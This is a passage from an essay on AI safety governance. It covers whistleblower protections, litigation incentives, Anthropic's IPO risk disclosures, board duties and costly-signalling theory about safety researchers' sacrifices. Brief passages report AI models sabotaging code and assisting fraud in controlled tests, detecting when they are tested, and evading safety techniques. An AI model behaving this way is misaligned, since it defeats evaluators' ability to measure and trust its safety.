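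California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, roughly follows that distinction. It protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, and must publish and follow a safety framework. Ignoring their own policy can therefore now be a violation that staff may report.

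The law still leaves out a lot:

- It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer like Shaya Zarkesh might not qualify.
- A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harmed hundreds of vulnerable users one at a time wouldn't count.
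- It doesn't protect going to the press.

European rules are broader in some ways. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including contractors and former staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting such a risk is more likely to be illegal. But most of the people who build these models work in the United States, where rights under EU law would be hard to enforce.

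US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the danger involves breaking the law. Workers couldn't sign those rights away. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

People who never worked for an AI company can also face legal bills. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its plans to restructure. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and people who aren't part of a lawsuit can receive one.

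Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigned for SB 53. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home during dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, said OpenAI demanded records of his group's contacts with journalists, politicians and others about OpenAI's restructuring. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk wasn't funding him if it had asked. He also said that insurers later refused to cover his group.

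OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had joined the case by filing a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind the group. He called the subpoena a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

Asking about Musk's money seems reasonable, since OpenAI was accusing him of trying to damage it, but that accusation is a weaker reason to request messages about a state safety bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small non-profit has to pay a lawyer to respond, and other critics will notice. Achiam, who had written a year earlier that people were free to worry about AI in public, criticised the subpoenas and said that his criticism might put his career at risk.

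### When lawsuits make a company more careful

In principle, a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Lawsuits seem to have had a similar effect on chatbot companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A week after the suit, it announced parental controls. Character.AI, another chatbot company, faced similar suits and later barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Bad publicity and pressure from regulators could also explain both changes. By June 2026 OpenAI faced several wrongful-death suits over self-harm and violence, according to Fortune (2026).

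The incentive is much weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion considers a release that has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its expected loss is only $15 billion. If it stands to make $20 billion from the release, the threat of lawsuits won't stop it.

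Insurance often helps with this problem in other industries, since an insurer that would have to pay has a reason to inspect the factory first. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### When lawsuits make a company avoid finding out

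A company can be liable for harm it didn't foresee, but a court will usually treat it more harshly if it knew about the danger and went ahead. Finding out about a danger can therefore increase what a company has to pay if it is sued. The Raine family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. The family's lawyers wouldn't have had that number if OpenAI hadn't monitored for self-harm.

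Whether a company gains from looking for a problem depends a lot on the cost of fixing it. Suppose there's a 10% chance that a model has a harmful flaw, and a $1 million test would reveal it. If the company releases a flawed model, it will pay $100 million in damages if it didn't know about the flaw and $300 million if it did.

| | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
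| A $20 million fix exists | $10m | $3m |
| The only remedy is withdrawing the model, which costs $400 million | $10m | $31m |

In the second case the company would rather pay the $300 million than withdraw the model, so testing makes its position worse. A purely self-interested company would therefore test only for flaws it can repair cheaply. That is worrying for AI safety, because nobody has a cheap fix for a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. Courts could reduce the problem by punishing companies as severely for failing to test as for ignoring a bad result. Skipping the test would then cost $30 million on average, almost the same as running it.

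Under American law, if a company makes its product safer after an accident, an injured person generally can't use the improvement to prove that the company was negligent. But courts often don't extend this protection to the company's internal investigation of what went wrong, so writing down the cause can create more legal risk than fixing it.

The best-documented dispute about this concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers, and lawyers suing Meta relied heavily on such material. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's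 safety, in its virtual reality division.

The next month a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about teenagers' mental health to limit the company's liability. She ruled that Meta couldn't keep those communications secret as legal advice. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

School districts suing Meta have also pointed to a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The districts say Meta hid bad news, while Meta says the method was flawed because participants' expectations could have affected their answers. That is a real weakness in such a study, so it would help to know whether Meta also shelved studies with the same weakness when the results made Facebook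 look good.

AI companies still publish worrying research. The Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that Anthropic has reported that its models sabotaged code and assisted fraud in controlled tests. Nobody was hurt in those tests, so they provide little basis for a lawsuit. Research on whether Claude or ChatGPT is harming its current users would be much more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, so the risk of being sued would probably discourage that research most.

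### Why Anthropic warned investors about extinction

A company that sells shares to the public has nearly the opposite incentive about what to write down, because investors can sue if its prospectus leaves out an important risk and the share price later falls. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. The directors, the executives who sign and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show they investigated properly. If a hidden danger halved the value of Anthropic's shares, buyers in its $81 billion offering could claim up to about $40 billion.

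Anthropic accordingly told investors in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It spent 93 of the filing's 335 pages on risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which also develops AI, spent 38 of more than 250 pages on them. Anthropic admitted that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. It also wrote that models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

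These warnings could hurt Anthropic in a product-liability suit. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) points out that the prospectus acknowledges that regular use of Anthropic's products could affect mental health and cognitive development in ways nobody fully understands, and that children may be especially vulnerable. A family suing Anthropic could quote this to show that the company knew of these risks. So going public forces a company to put in writing some risks that its product-liability lawyers might prefer to leave out.

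Listing may also help some employees. US law protects staff at listed companies who report that their company is misleading shareholders, and the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can reward them if their information leads to large penalties. If our evaluator learned that Anthropic had misled investors by understating a risk, they could report it as a securities violation, even if the model was legal.

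But securities law protects investors, so a danger only has to appear in the prospectus if it could affect the value of their shares. Anthropic has to explain how a safety incident at a competitor might hurt its business, but it doesn't have to estimate how many people its own models might kill. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about risks to anyone but investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

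### Does the warning show what Anthropic believes?

The State of AI argued before the filing that Anthropic had risked little by talking about extinction, and that such talk would become more serious once it had to go into a signed legal document. That is true of reassurances, since Anthropic's directors would have taken a big personal risk if the company had told investors that its models were certainly safe. But warnings reduce the risk of being sued, because investors sue over risks a company left out and hardly ever over risks it exaggerated. A company that privately put the chance of extinction at one in a million might still include the warning on its lawyers' advice.

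By then, Anthropic also had little choice but to include the warning. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. After that, a prospectus that didn't mention the danger would have been an obvious target for a lawsuit. The warning therefore adds little evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe beyond what they had already said in public, when no law required them to.

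The warning in Anthropic's prospectus might have put buyers off, which would make it more meaningful. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*) that small investors had every reason to question the company's path. But Anthropic still raised $81 billion, so the warning can't have cost it very much.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi also criticizes the filing's wording as too mild, saying that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic's leaders may be less worried than they claim, or the wording may just reflect that lawyers wrote it. Companies generally describe risks as things that "could" happen, though a US appeals court ruled in 2023 that Facebook may have misled investors by presenting the misuse of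 users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened.

The filing is more informative where Anthropic admits more than it needs to for legal protection. A general warning about extinction would probably have satisfied the lawyers. But Anthropic says that its models can tell when it is testing them, and that this limits what the tests show. That admission gives outsiders a reason to doubt its safety reports, including the favourable ones.

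### What directors may give up for safety

Suppose the evaluator's report reaches Anthropic's board, and withholding the model would cost $20 billion. Directors of an ordinary company could probably still withhold it. American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and without a personal conflict, and the board could argue that a disaster would cost shareholders more. The decision would be harder to defend if the directors couldn't make that argument, for instance because the danger would fall almost entirely on people other than shareholders.

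Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors can therefore lawfully accept a permanent loss. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities because of this balancing duty, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

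The difference between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation is clearest when the company is being sold. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told AP that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

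The law permits directors to give up profit for safety but hardly ever requires it. A court will normally accept a director's decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. Withholding a risky model would pass that test, and in most cases so would releasing it. Under Delaware law, owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing shareholders' interests against the public's. A co-founder with $20 billion of stock can therefore count as having no conflict when deciding whether to release a model that would raise the stock's price.

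Very few people can challenge the decision. Only shareholders can sue a board for failing to balance these interests properly, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. A 2% stake in OpenAI, which is also a public benefit corporation, would be worth about $17 billion at its March valuation. Brockman could sue alone, but an ordinary employee couldn't. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, which is about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the listing price. Our evaluator could easily qualify by exercising the vested half of their options.

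People who own no shares have no such right, even if the company exists partly for their benefit. Anthropic's legal form allows directors to consider the public, but the company acknowledged when explaining why it created its trust that this form doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. If a Claude model helped to sabotage a laboratory, people living nearby could sue for their injuries afterwards, but they couldn't ask a court beforehand to make the board weigh their safety against the company's profits.

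## What does a sacrifice tell an outside observer?

People outside an AI company can rarely force its board to consider their safety, so they often have to decide how far to trust the people in charge. It doesn't help much when a safety leader says that safety comes before money, since a greedy leader would say the same. Giving up a few million dollars is better evidence, though how much better depends on who else would have done it.

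In this section, a sincere safety leader is one who believes what they say about the dangers of AI and would give something up to act on it. An insincere leader says the same things because doing so is useful. A leader who is unknowingly biased by their shares still counts as sincere.

### Why cost can reveal belief

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how employers could learn something from a degree even if it taught nothing useful. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart before hiring. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, perhaps because the latter find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1.

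Suppose employers require 1.5 units of education. That would cost the less productive workers 1.5, more than they would gain, so they don't study. It would cost the more productive workers only 0.75, so they do. Employers then find that their guess about each group was right. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same result. Below 1 everyone would study, and above 2 nobody would.

Spence's example gives a general condition for a costly signal, an act that shows something about a person because someone without that trait would find it too expensive. If B is the benefit of being believed, the act separates sincere people from insincere ones only when:

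cost to a sincere person ≤ B < cost to an insincere person

A large cost isn't enough, because it has to be larger for the insincere.

An observer can sometimes learn from a resignation whether someone believes their own public warnings about AI. Suppose two colleagues would each forfeit $4 million of unvested shares by resigning, and neither could spend the money for several years. Both say publicly that there is about a 50% chance that AI causes a catastrophe before then and makes the money worthless. One believes this, and so values the shares at about $2 million. The other privately puts the chance at 5%, and values them at $3.8 million. If resigning would bring each of them trust and influence that they value at $3 million, only the first resigns. If they valued these at $1 million, neither would resign, and at $5 million both would, so the observer couldn't tell them apart.

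This is partly why giving up money can reveal what someone believes about AI. The first colleague expects to get less use out of the money, and may be no more generous than the second.

But expecting a catastrophe can also make money more valuable. A researcher who thinks that $4 million of safety research could help prevent the disaster has a strong reason to keep the shares and donate them. Giving them up might then be a bigger sacrifice for a sincere researcher than for an insincere one, and Spence's condition would fail.

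Spence counts psychic costs as well as financial ones. Someone who thinks their employer is doing something terrible may be miserable at work, and so give up less by leaving than a colleague who enjoys the job. He also points out that people needn't think of themselves as signalling. A researcher may resign because they can't stand the job any longer, without caring how it looks, and outsiders can still learn from the resignation.

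Leaving is also easier for some people for reasons unrelated to sincerity, such as having inherited money, having a better offer or expecting to be fired next month. If these differences explain most resignations, then a resignation mainly shows that leaving was relatively easy for that person.

Outsiders also seldom find out whether an AI safety leader was sincere, so a mistaken belief about what sacrifices mean could last for decades. Employers, by contrast, eventually see how productive each new worker is and can correct a mistaken belief about what a degree means.

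Signals can also be wasteful. If the two groups in Spence's example are the same size and nobody studies, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the requirement of 1.5 units of education, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive get 2 minus the 0.75 they spend on education, or 1.25, so both groups are worse off. If the public believed only those researchers who had given up a fortune, honest researchers would bear a similar loss. That loss might be worth it for AI, since knowing whom to trust with a dangerous model has a value that Spence's example leaves out, but it is still a reason to prefer the smallest sacrifice that separates honest researchers from the rest.

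### How far to update on one sacrifice

In practice, a sacrifice never perfectly separates sincere people from insincere ones. Some insincere people will make it by miscalculation or for the attention, and many sincere people won't make it. Outsiders can allow for this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an act if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

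Suppose there are 2,000 safety leaders, half of them sincere, and that 10% of the sincere and 1% of the insincere would give up their equity. Then 100 sincere and 10 insincere leaders give it up, a likelihood ratio of 10. If an outsider knows only that a leader gave up their equity, the probability that the leader is sincere rises from 50% to about 91%. Of the 1,890 who keep their equity, 900 are sincere, so the probability for any one of them falls from 50% to about 48%.

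The percentages in this example are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Sincere people who give up equity | Insincere people who give up equity | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity if they give it up | Chance of sincerity if they keep it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 91% | 48% |
| 10% | 5% | 2 | 67% | 49% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 99% | 47% |
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 98% | 34% |
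| 90% | 1% | 90 | 99% | 9% |

How strongly a sacrifice indicates sincerity depends mostly on how rarely insincere people make it. If public admiration raised the share of insincere people willing to make it from 1% to 5%, the sacrifice would lose most of its value as evidence.

The outsider's prior belief also matters. Someone who thinks one safety leader in ten is sincere should move from 10% to 53% on seeing the same sacrifice, and someone who starts at 80% should move to 98%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from a resignation is and still disagree about whether to trust the person who resigned.

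Nobody has measured these rates for AI researchers, but an experiment with much smaller stakes suggests that a likelihood ratio of 10 may be too high. In *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* (Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, 2023), Americans played a game in which four people each put money into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping their own money. A first round showed which of the 337 players tended to match other people's contributions and which played more selfishly. Each player then got $2 and chose between two groups, one of which required them to forfeit some of the money as a sign that they would contribute a lot.

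About 42% of the cooperative players and 26% of the selfish ones paid to join. That is a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, so seeing someone pay would raise a 50% chance that they are cooperative to 62%. Still, players who paid went on to contribute 60% of their remaining money, compared with 47% for the others.

More surprisingly, the cheaper signal worked better. When joining cost 5 cents, 45% of cooperative players and 20% of selfish ones paid. When it cost 30 cents, 38% of cooperative players and 33% of selfish ones paid, which is too close to show a real difference. Lang and colleagues suggest that selfish players expected the expensive group to attract generous people whom they could exploit. If so, raising the cost also raised B in Spence's condition for the people it was meant to keep out. The same could happen in AI safety. A researcher who gives up a fortune may gain more trust than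 one who gives up a month's pay, and that trust could be very valuable to someone who intends to misuse it.

The players risked cents, and Lang and colleagues measured how cooperative people were, not whether they believed what they said. So 1.6 is no better than 10 as an estimate of the ratio for AI researchers. But their result does show that a signal can work roughly as the theory predicts and still leave an observer quite unsure about any one person.

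### What a missing sacrifice shows

An outsider should usually infer very little from a safety leader keeping their shares. In the first example, 90% of sincere people kept theirs. They might have children to support, plan to donate the money, think they can do more good inside the company, or never have considered giving up the shares. Keeping the shares becomes strong evidence of insincerity only if nearly every sincere person would have given them up, as in the last row of the table.

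Lang and colleagues found something similar when they made teams compete for money. Players who paid the 30-cent cost contributed 83% of what they had left, far more than the other players, but only 29 of 156 paid it. An observer who treated everyone who refused as selfish would have misjudged most of the cooperative players.

A lack of sacrifice is more informative when it extends to a whole group. Suppose a company has 100 safety leaders, half of them sincere, and that, as before, 10% of sincere leaders and 1% of the others give up their equity. We would expect five or six to do so, and if they decide independently, the chance that none does is only about 0.3%. An outsider who learned that nobody had done so should conclude that some assumption was wrong. The outsider couldn't tell from this alone whether the company had fewer sincere people than expected or whether its sincere people gave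 up equity much less often than 10% of the time, for instance because they had persuaded one another that keeping the money and donating it does more good.

To draw conclusions from a lack of sacrifices, outsiders also need to know that none were made. People who turn down shares when they join a company have little reason to announce it, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them. If half of all sacrifices stay private, not having heard of one is even weaker evidence.

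Breaking a promise to make a sacrifice is much more revealing. Suppose a leader has publicly promised to sell all their shares by a certain date, and that 80% of sincere people and 30% of insincere people would keep that promise. If the date passes and the leader still owns the shares, the chance that they are sincere falls from 50% to 22%. People often accuse safety researchers of hypocrisy for warning about AI while owning stock in an AI company. This accusation has some force if the researcher promised to sell the stock, but very little otherwise.

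### Comparing a large sacrifice with a small one

One person gives up $2 million, which is 85% of their family's wealth. Another has $20 billion and gives away 80% of it. The second person gives 8,000 times as much but still has $4 billion, while the first person's family has about $353,000 left.

To compare what the two have lost, economists need to assume how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which they describe with a number called relative risk aversion. At 0, an extra dollar matters equally to everyone. At 1, someone with ten times as much wealth cares a tenth as much about an extra dollar, and at 2 they care a hundredth as much.

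A value of 1 gives logarithmic utility, the assumption from earlier that equal percentage losses are equally bad. The loss is the natural logarithm of wealth before divided by wealth after. That comes to ln(1/0.15) = 1.90 for the first person and ln(1/0.20) = 1.61 for the second, so the two sacrifices are about equally painful. At a value of 2, the loss is 1 divided by wealth after, minus 1 divided by wealth before:

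| Relative risk aversion | First person's loss | Second person's loss | Whose loss is larger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 million | 16 billion | The second, by 8,000 times |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.61 | The first, by 1.2 times |
| 2 | 0.0000024 | 0.0000000002 | The first, by about 12,000 times |

(The losses in different rows are in different units, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

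The comparison also depends on whether wealth includes future earnings. A researcher who gives up $2 million may be able to earn another $3 million over the rest of their career. Counting that as wealth reduces their logarithmic loss from 1.90 to 0.47, well below the billionaire's 1.61. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the researcher's loss is still about 560 times the billionaire's, down from 12,000 times.

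Claims that one person has sacrificed more than another therefore often depend on a judgment about how much money is worth to the rich. An admirer of the billionaire can compare the dollars given, while an admirer of the researcher can compare what each has left, and no fact about either gift will settle who sacrificed more.

An outside observer doesn't have to settle how much each sacrifice hurt. The likelihood ratio compares sincere and insincere people in the same position, so it depends on how likely an insincere researcher would be to give up 85% of what their family owns, and how likely an insincere billionaire would be to give away 80%. A person with $4 billion left can still buy almost anything, and a gift of $16 billion brings a great deal of admiration and influence. Insincere billionaires may well make such gifts more often than insincere researchers give up most of their savings.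 In that case, the researcher's act would be stronger evidence of sincerity even if the two sacrifices hurt equally.

### Paying now or risking a cost later

A safety leader can show commitment without giving up anything today. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a country's leader can make a threat or promise believable. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands, usually by making a public commitment that voters at home would punish them for breaking.

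An evaluator who permanently gives away their shares has sunk a cost. An evaluator who announces that they will resign if the company releases a model before publishing its test results has tied their hands. They give up nothing when they make the announcement, but going back on it would be embarrassing.

A sunk cost shows what someone was once willing to do but doesn't oblige them to do anything afterwards. However, giving up shares removes one reason to approve a risky model, whether or not the person was sincere. A promise that ties someone's hands gives them a reason to behave well later, but only if others can tell when they break it. A promise to resign "if the company becomes reckless" doesn't give them that reason, because they can always deny that the company has become reckless.

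In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. That advantage depends on an audience that reliably punishes broken promises. A prime minister who backs down may lose an election, whereas an AI company that drops a promise to delay its models could well please its investors, even if it upsets some staff and customers.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek noted that Fearon's two categories differ in two ways. A sunk cost comes at the start and is the same whatever the person does next, while the cost in tied hands comes later and depends on what the person does. Quek added the two missing combinations. Instalment costs, such as the cost of maintaining a military base, come later but don't depend on what the person does. Reducible costs come at the start, but people can recover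 them by doing what they said they would. For example, someone who threatens to move out can pack their bags first, and the effort is wasted only if they stay.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. The brief is mainly about governments and companies, but individuals can use the same methods:

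| Kind of cost | Example from *Decoding Intentions* | Example for a safety leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | Building facilities to test AI models | Giving shares away permanently |
| Tied hands | Publicly committing to test models | Promising to resign if the company skips a named test |
| Instalment | Continuing to verify AI systems over time | Taking a lower-paid job at a non-profit |
| Reducible | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily | Paying a lawyer now to prepare for speaking out |

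The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if they back down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs badly, because a sunk cost is lost whether or not the sender backs down.

Some of the brief's examples may also fail Spence's condition. A testing facility helps a company make products that work, and a company that understands its models better can probably improve them faster. A company that cared only about profit might pay for both. An outsider would learn more from spending with no commercial use, or from a test that the company runs even though it can only delay a release.

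A revocable pledge is a promise to give money away that the giver can legally withdraw. It is an instalment cost that the giver may never have to pay. Quek observes that signals of this kind may need support from something that ties the sender's hands. Publicity can provide some of that support, because withdrawing a famous pledge would be humiliating. It works less well if the pledge has no deadline, since the giver can postpone the gift for years without breaking their word.

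### How observers misread sacrifices

Quek also tested how people react to each kind of cost. He told 1,707 Americans that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory, and that the threat had cost X nothing, a little (2 out of 10) or a great deal (10 out of 10). They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
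| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Except with reducible costs, a small cost was no more convincing than none. Scores fell slightly, though by too little to rule out chance. One explanation is that choosing a small cost when a larger one was possible looks half-hearted. Instalment costs worked worst. Even the high one wasn't significantly more convincing than no cost, perhaps because people discount future costs. If the public treats AI leaders the same way, it will take little notice of a chief executive who gives up a small part of their shares, or of a pledge that will take decades to carry out.

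Being sceptical about distant pledges seems reasonable, but ignoring small costs may be a mistake. In Lang's first experiment, the 5-cent signal distinguished cooperative players from selfish ones, while the 30-cent signal barely did. The two studies are very different, since one is about imaginary countries close to war and the other is about small sums of money. Still, they suggest that an unimpressive sacrifice can be informative and that an impressive one may not be.

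People who make sacrifices may misjudge the reaction as well. In an earlier set of experiments, reported in Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, players who had a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to burn money to prove it. Those who burned money expected their opponents to back down more often than the opponents actually did. A researcher who forfeits millions to warn the public may likewise expect the public to see how serious they are, and find that it hardly notices.

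Observers can also make the opposite error and be too impressed by a sacrifice. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* (2007), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposes an explanation for why sacrifices are so persuasive. People learn most of what they know from others, who sometimes lie, so it helps to watch for acts that would be foolish for someone who didn't believe what they were saying. These became known as credibility-enhancing displays. Someone who says that a rope bridge is safe and then walks across it is more convincing than someone who only says so, even though a person who believes the bridge is safe gives up almost nothing by crossing. Henrich uses this theory to explain extravagant acts such as ritual mutilation, animal sacrifice and martyrdom.

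Henrich's account differs a little from Spence's, in which workers pay for education to get a higher wage. A credibility-enhancing display may not be intended as a signal at all. A researcher who expects a catastrophe and stops saving for retirement may not be trying to persuade anyone, but friends who notice may still start to worry about AI.

Martyrdom also shows the limits of this kind of evidence. People have died for religions that contradict one another, so many of them must have died for false beliefs. Their deaths are excellent evidence that they held those beliefs, but do little to show that the beliefs were true. An instinct to copy people who act on their beliefs works well when mistakes show quickly, as when someone trusts an unsafe rope bridge and falls. It works much less well for predictions about advanced AI, because a researcher can act on a mistaken belief for years before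 anything contradicts it.

### Being sincere and being right

A sacrifice is evidence about whether a warning is true only because it is evidence about the person giving the warning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A sincere evaluator would call a dangerous model dangerous 80% of the time, and a safe one dangerous 40% of the time. An insincere evaluator, who enjoys the attention, calls half of all models dangerous whether or not they are. A warning from the sincere evaluator raises the chance of danger from 20% to about 33%, while a warning from the insincere one leaves it at 20%.

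Suppose an evaluator is as likely to be sincere as not. If they issue a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 20% to 27%. If they also give up their equity, with the likelihood ratio of 10 from before, it rises to 32%. Complete proof of their sincerity would raise it only to 33%, because sincere evaluators raise so many false alarms. If sincere evaluators raised false alarms just 10% of the time, a warning from one would raise the chance to 67%. In this example, outsiders would gain far more from learning how accurate the evaluator is than from becoming surer of their sincerity.

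A very large sacrifice might show that someone is unusually confident as well as sincere. That helps an observer only if confident people are right more often, and many of Moore's agents bet on wrong valuations.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues from psychological research that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He has also argued that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than those of novices, or even than chance. That seems too strong as a general claim about AI safety, where an expert can run tests that a novice couldn't design. It is more plausible for long-range forecasts, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040, and people make the largest sacrifices for beliefs of this kind.

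A researcher could be sincere, and right that a model is dangerous, but still show poor judgement in how they respond. For example, resigning might remove from the discussion the only person who would have argued for a delay. An observer can't tell from the size of the salary they gave up whether they considered this.

So a non-expert who has to choose between two disagreeing experts needs other evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes five kinds:

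- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether additional experts agree
- what people who can assess expertise think of them, including through formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policymakers ask questions very similar to Goldman's five. A sacrifice bears directly on only one of those five, interests and biases, and even there it rules out little besides greed. An expert who has given up all their shares may still have a reputation, a new employer or a circle of friends to protect.

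Goldman is also cautious about counting how many experts hold an opinion. If a hundred people hold it because they trust the same teacher, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion. Similarly, twenty researchers who resign after talking to one another for months have each shown that they are serious, but a single bad argument may have persuaded them all.

Goldman considers track records more promising because even a novice can sometimes check them. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse arrives when an astronomer said it would. A safety researcher who published predictions in 2024 about what AI models would be able to do by 2026 has given outsiders a similar way to check. Predicting capabilities well is better evidence of accuracy than giving up a fortune, though it doesn't guarantee good predictions about danger.

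Outsiders don't always need to trust the expert. If our evaluator publishes a test that anyone with access to the model can repeat, owning shares or giving them away doesn't change whether the result is true. Motives matter when outsiders have to take someone's word for something, such as what happened in a private meeting or whether an ambiguous result should worry them. They also matter because a person can make a sound argument and still leave out a test that came out badly.

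### Questions to ask about a sacrifice

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists three things that affect whether a signal of good intentions means what it appears to mean: how easily someone could fake it, how its meaning depends on context, and how that meaning shifts over time as people respond to perverse incentives. Because of the third, giving up a fortune becomes weaker evidence of good intentions once a few researchers have gained fame, job offers and invitations to advise governments by doing it.

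An outsider who hears that a safety leader has given something up could ask:

- How large was the sacrifice compared with what the person had, and how much do they have left? Future earnings count too.
- Can they reverse it? A completed gift is stronger evidence than a pledge, and a pledge with a legal obligation and a deadline is stronger than one without.
- What did they get in return? A new job, an audience, a tax deduction or more influence can make the net cost small or even negative.
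- When did they do it? Refusing shares before a company succeeds may cost little at the time, and resigning the week after a large share sale costs less than resigning the week before. Someone who expected to lose their job anyway gave up less than it seems.
- Can anyone else confirm it? A court record or company filing is better than the person's own account, especially for the claim that they could have kept the money.
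- What was it meant to show, and would people without that quality have done it too? In Lang's competitive games, players who had paid to join a group were also more willing to spend money on harming the rival team, 44% of them against 31% of the others. Their sacrifice showed loyalty to their own side, which is a different quality from concern for everyone, and a researcher who gives up a fortune for one side of the argument about AI may be showing the same thing.

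## What have individuals given up?

Few people in AI safety have given up anything that outsiders can put a figure on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, is the best-known exception. The figures for the $2 million sacrifice compared above with a billionaire's come from his case.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

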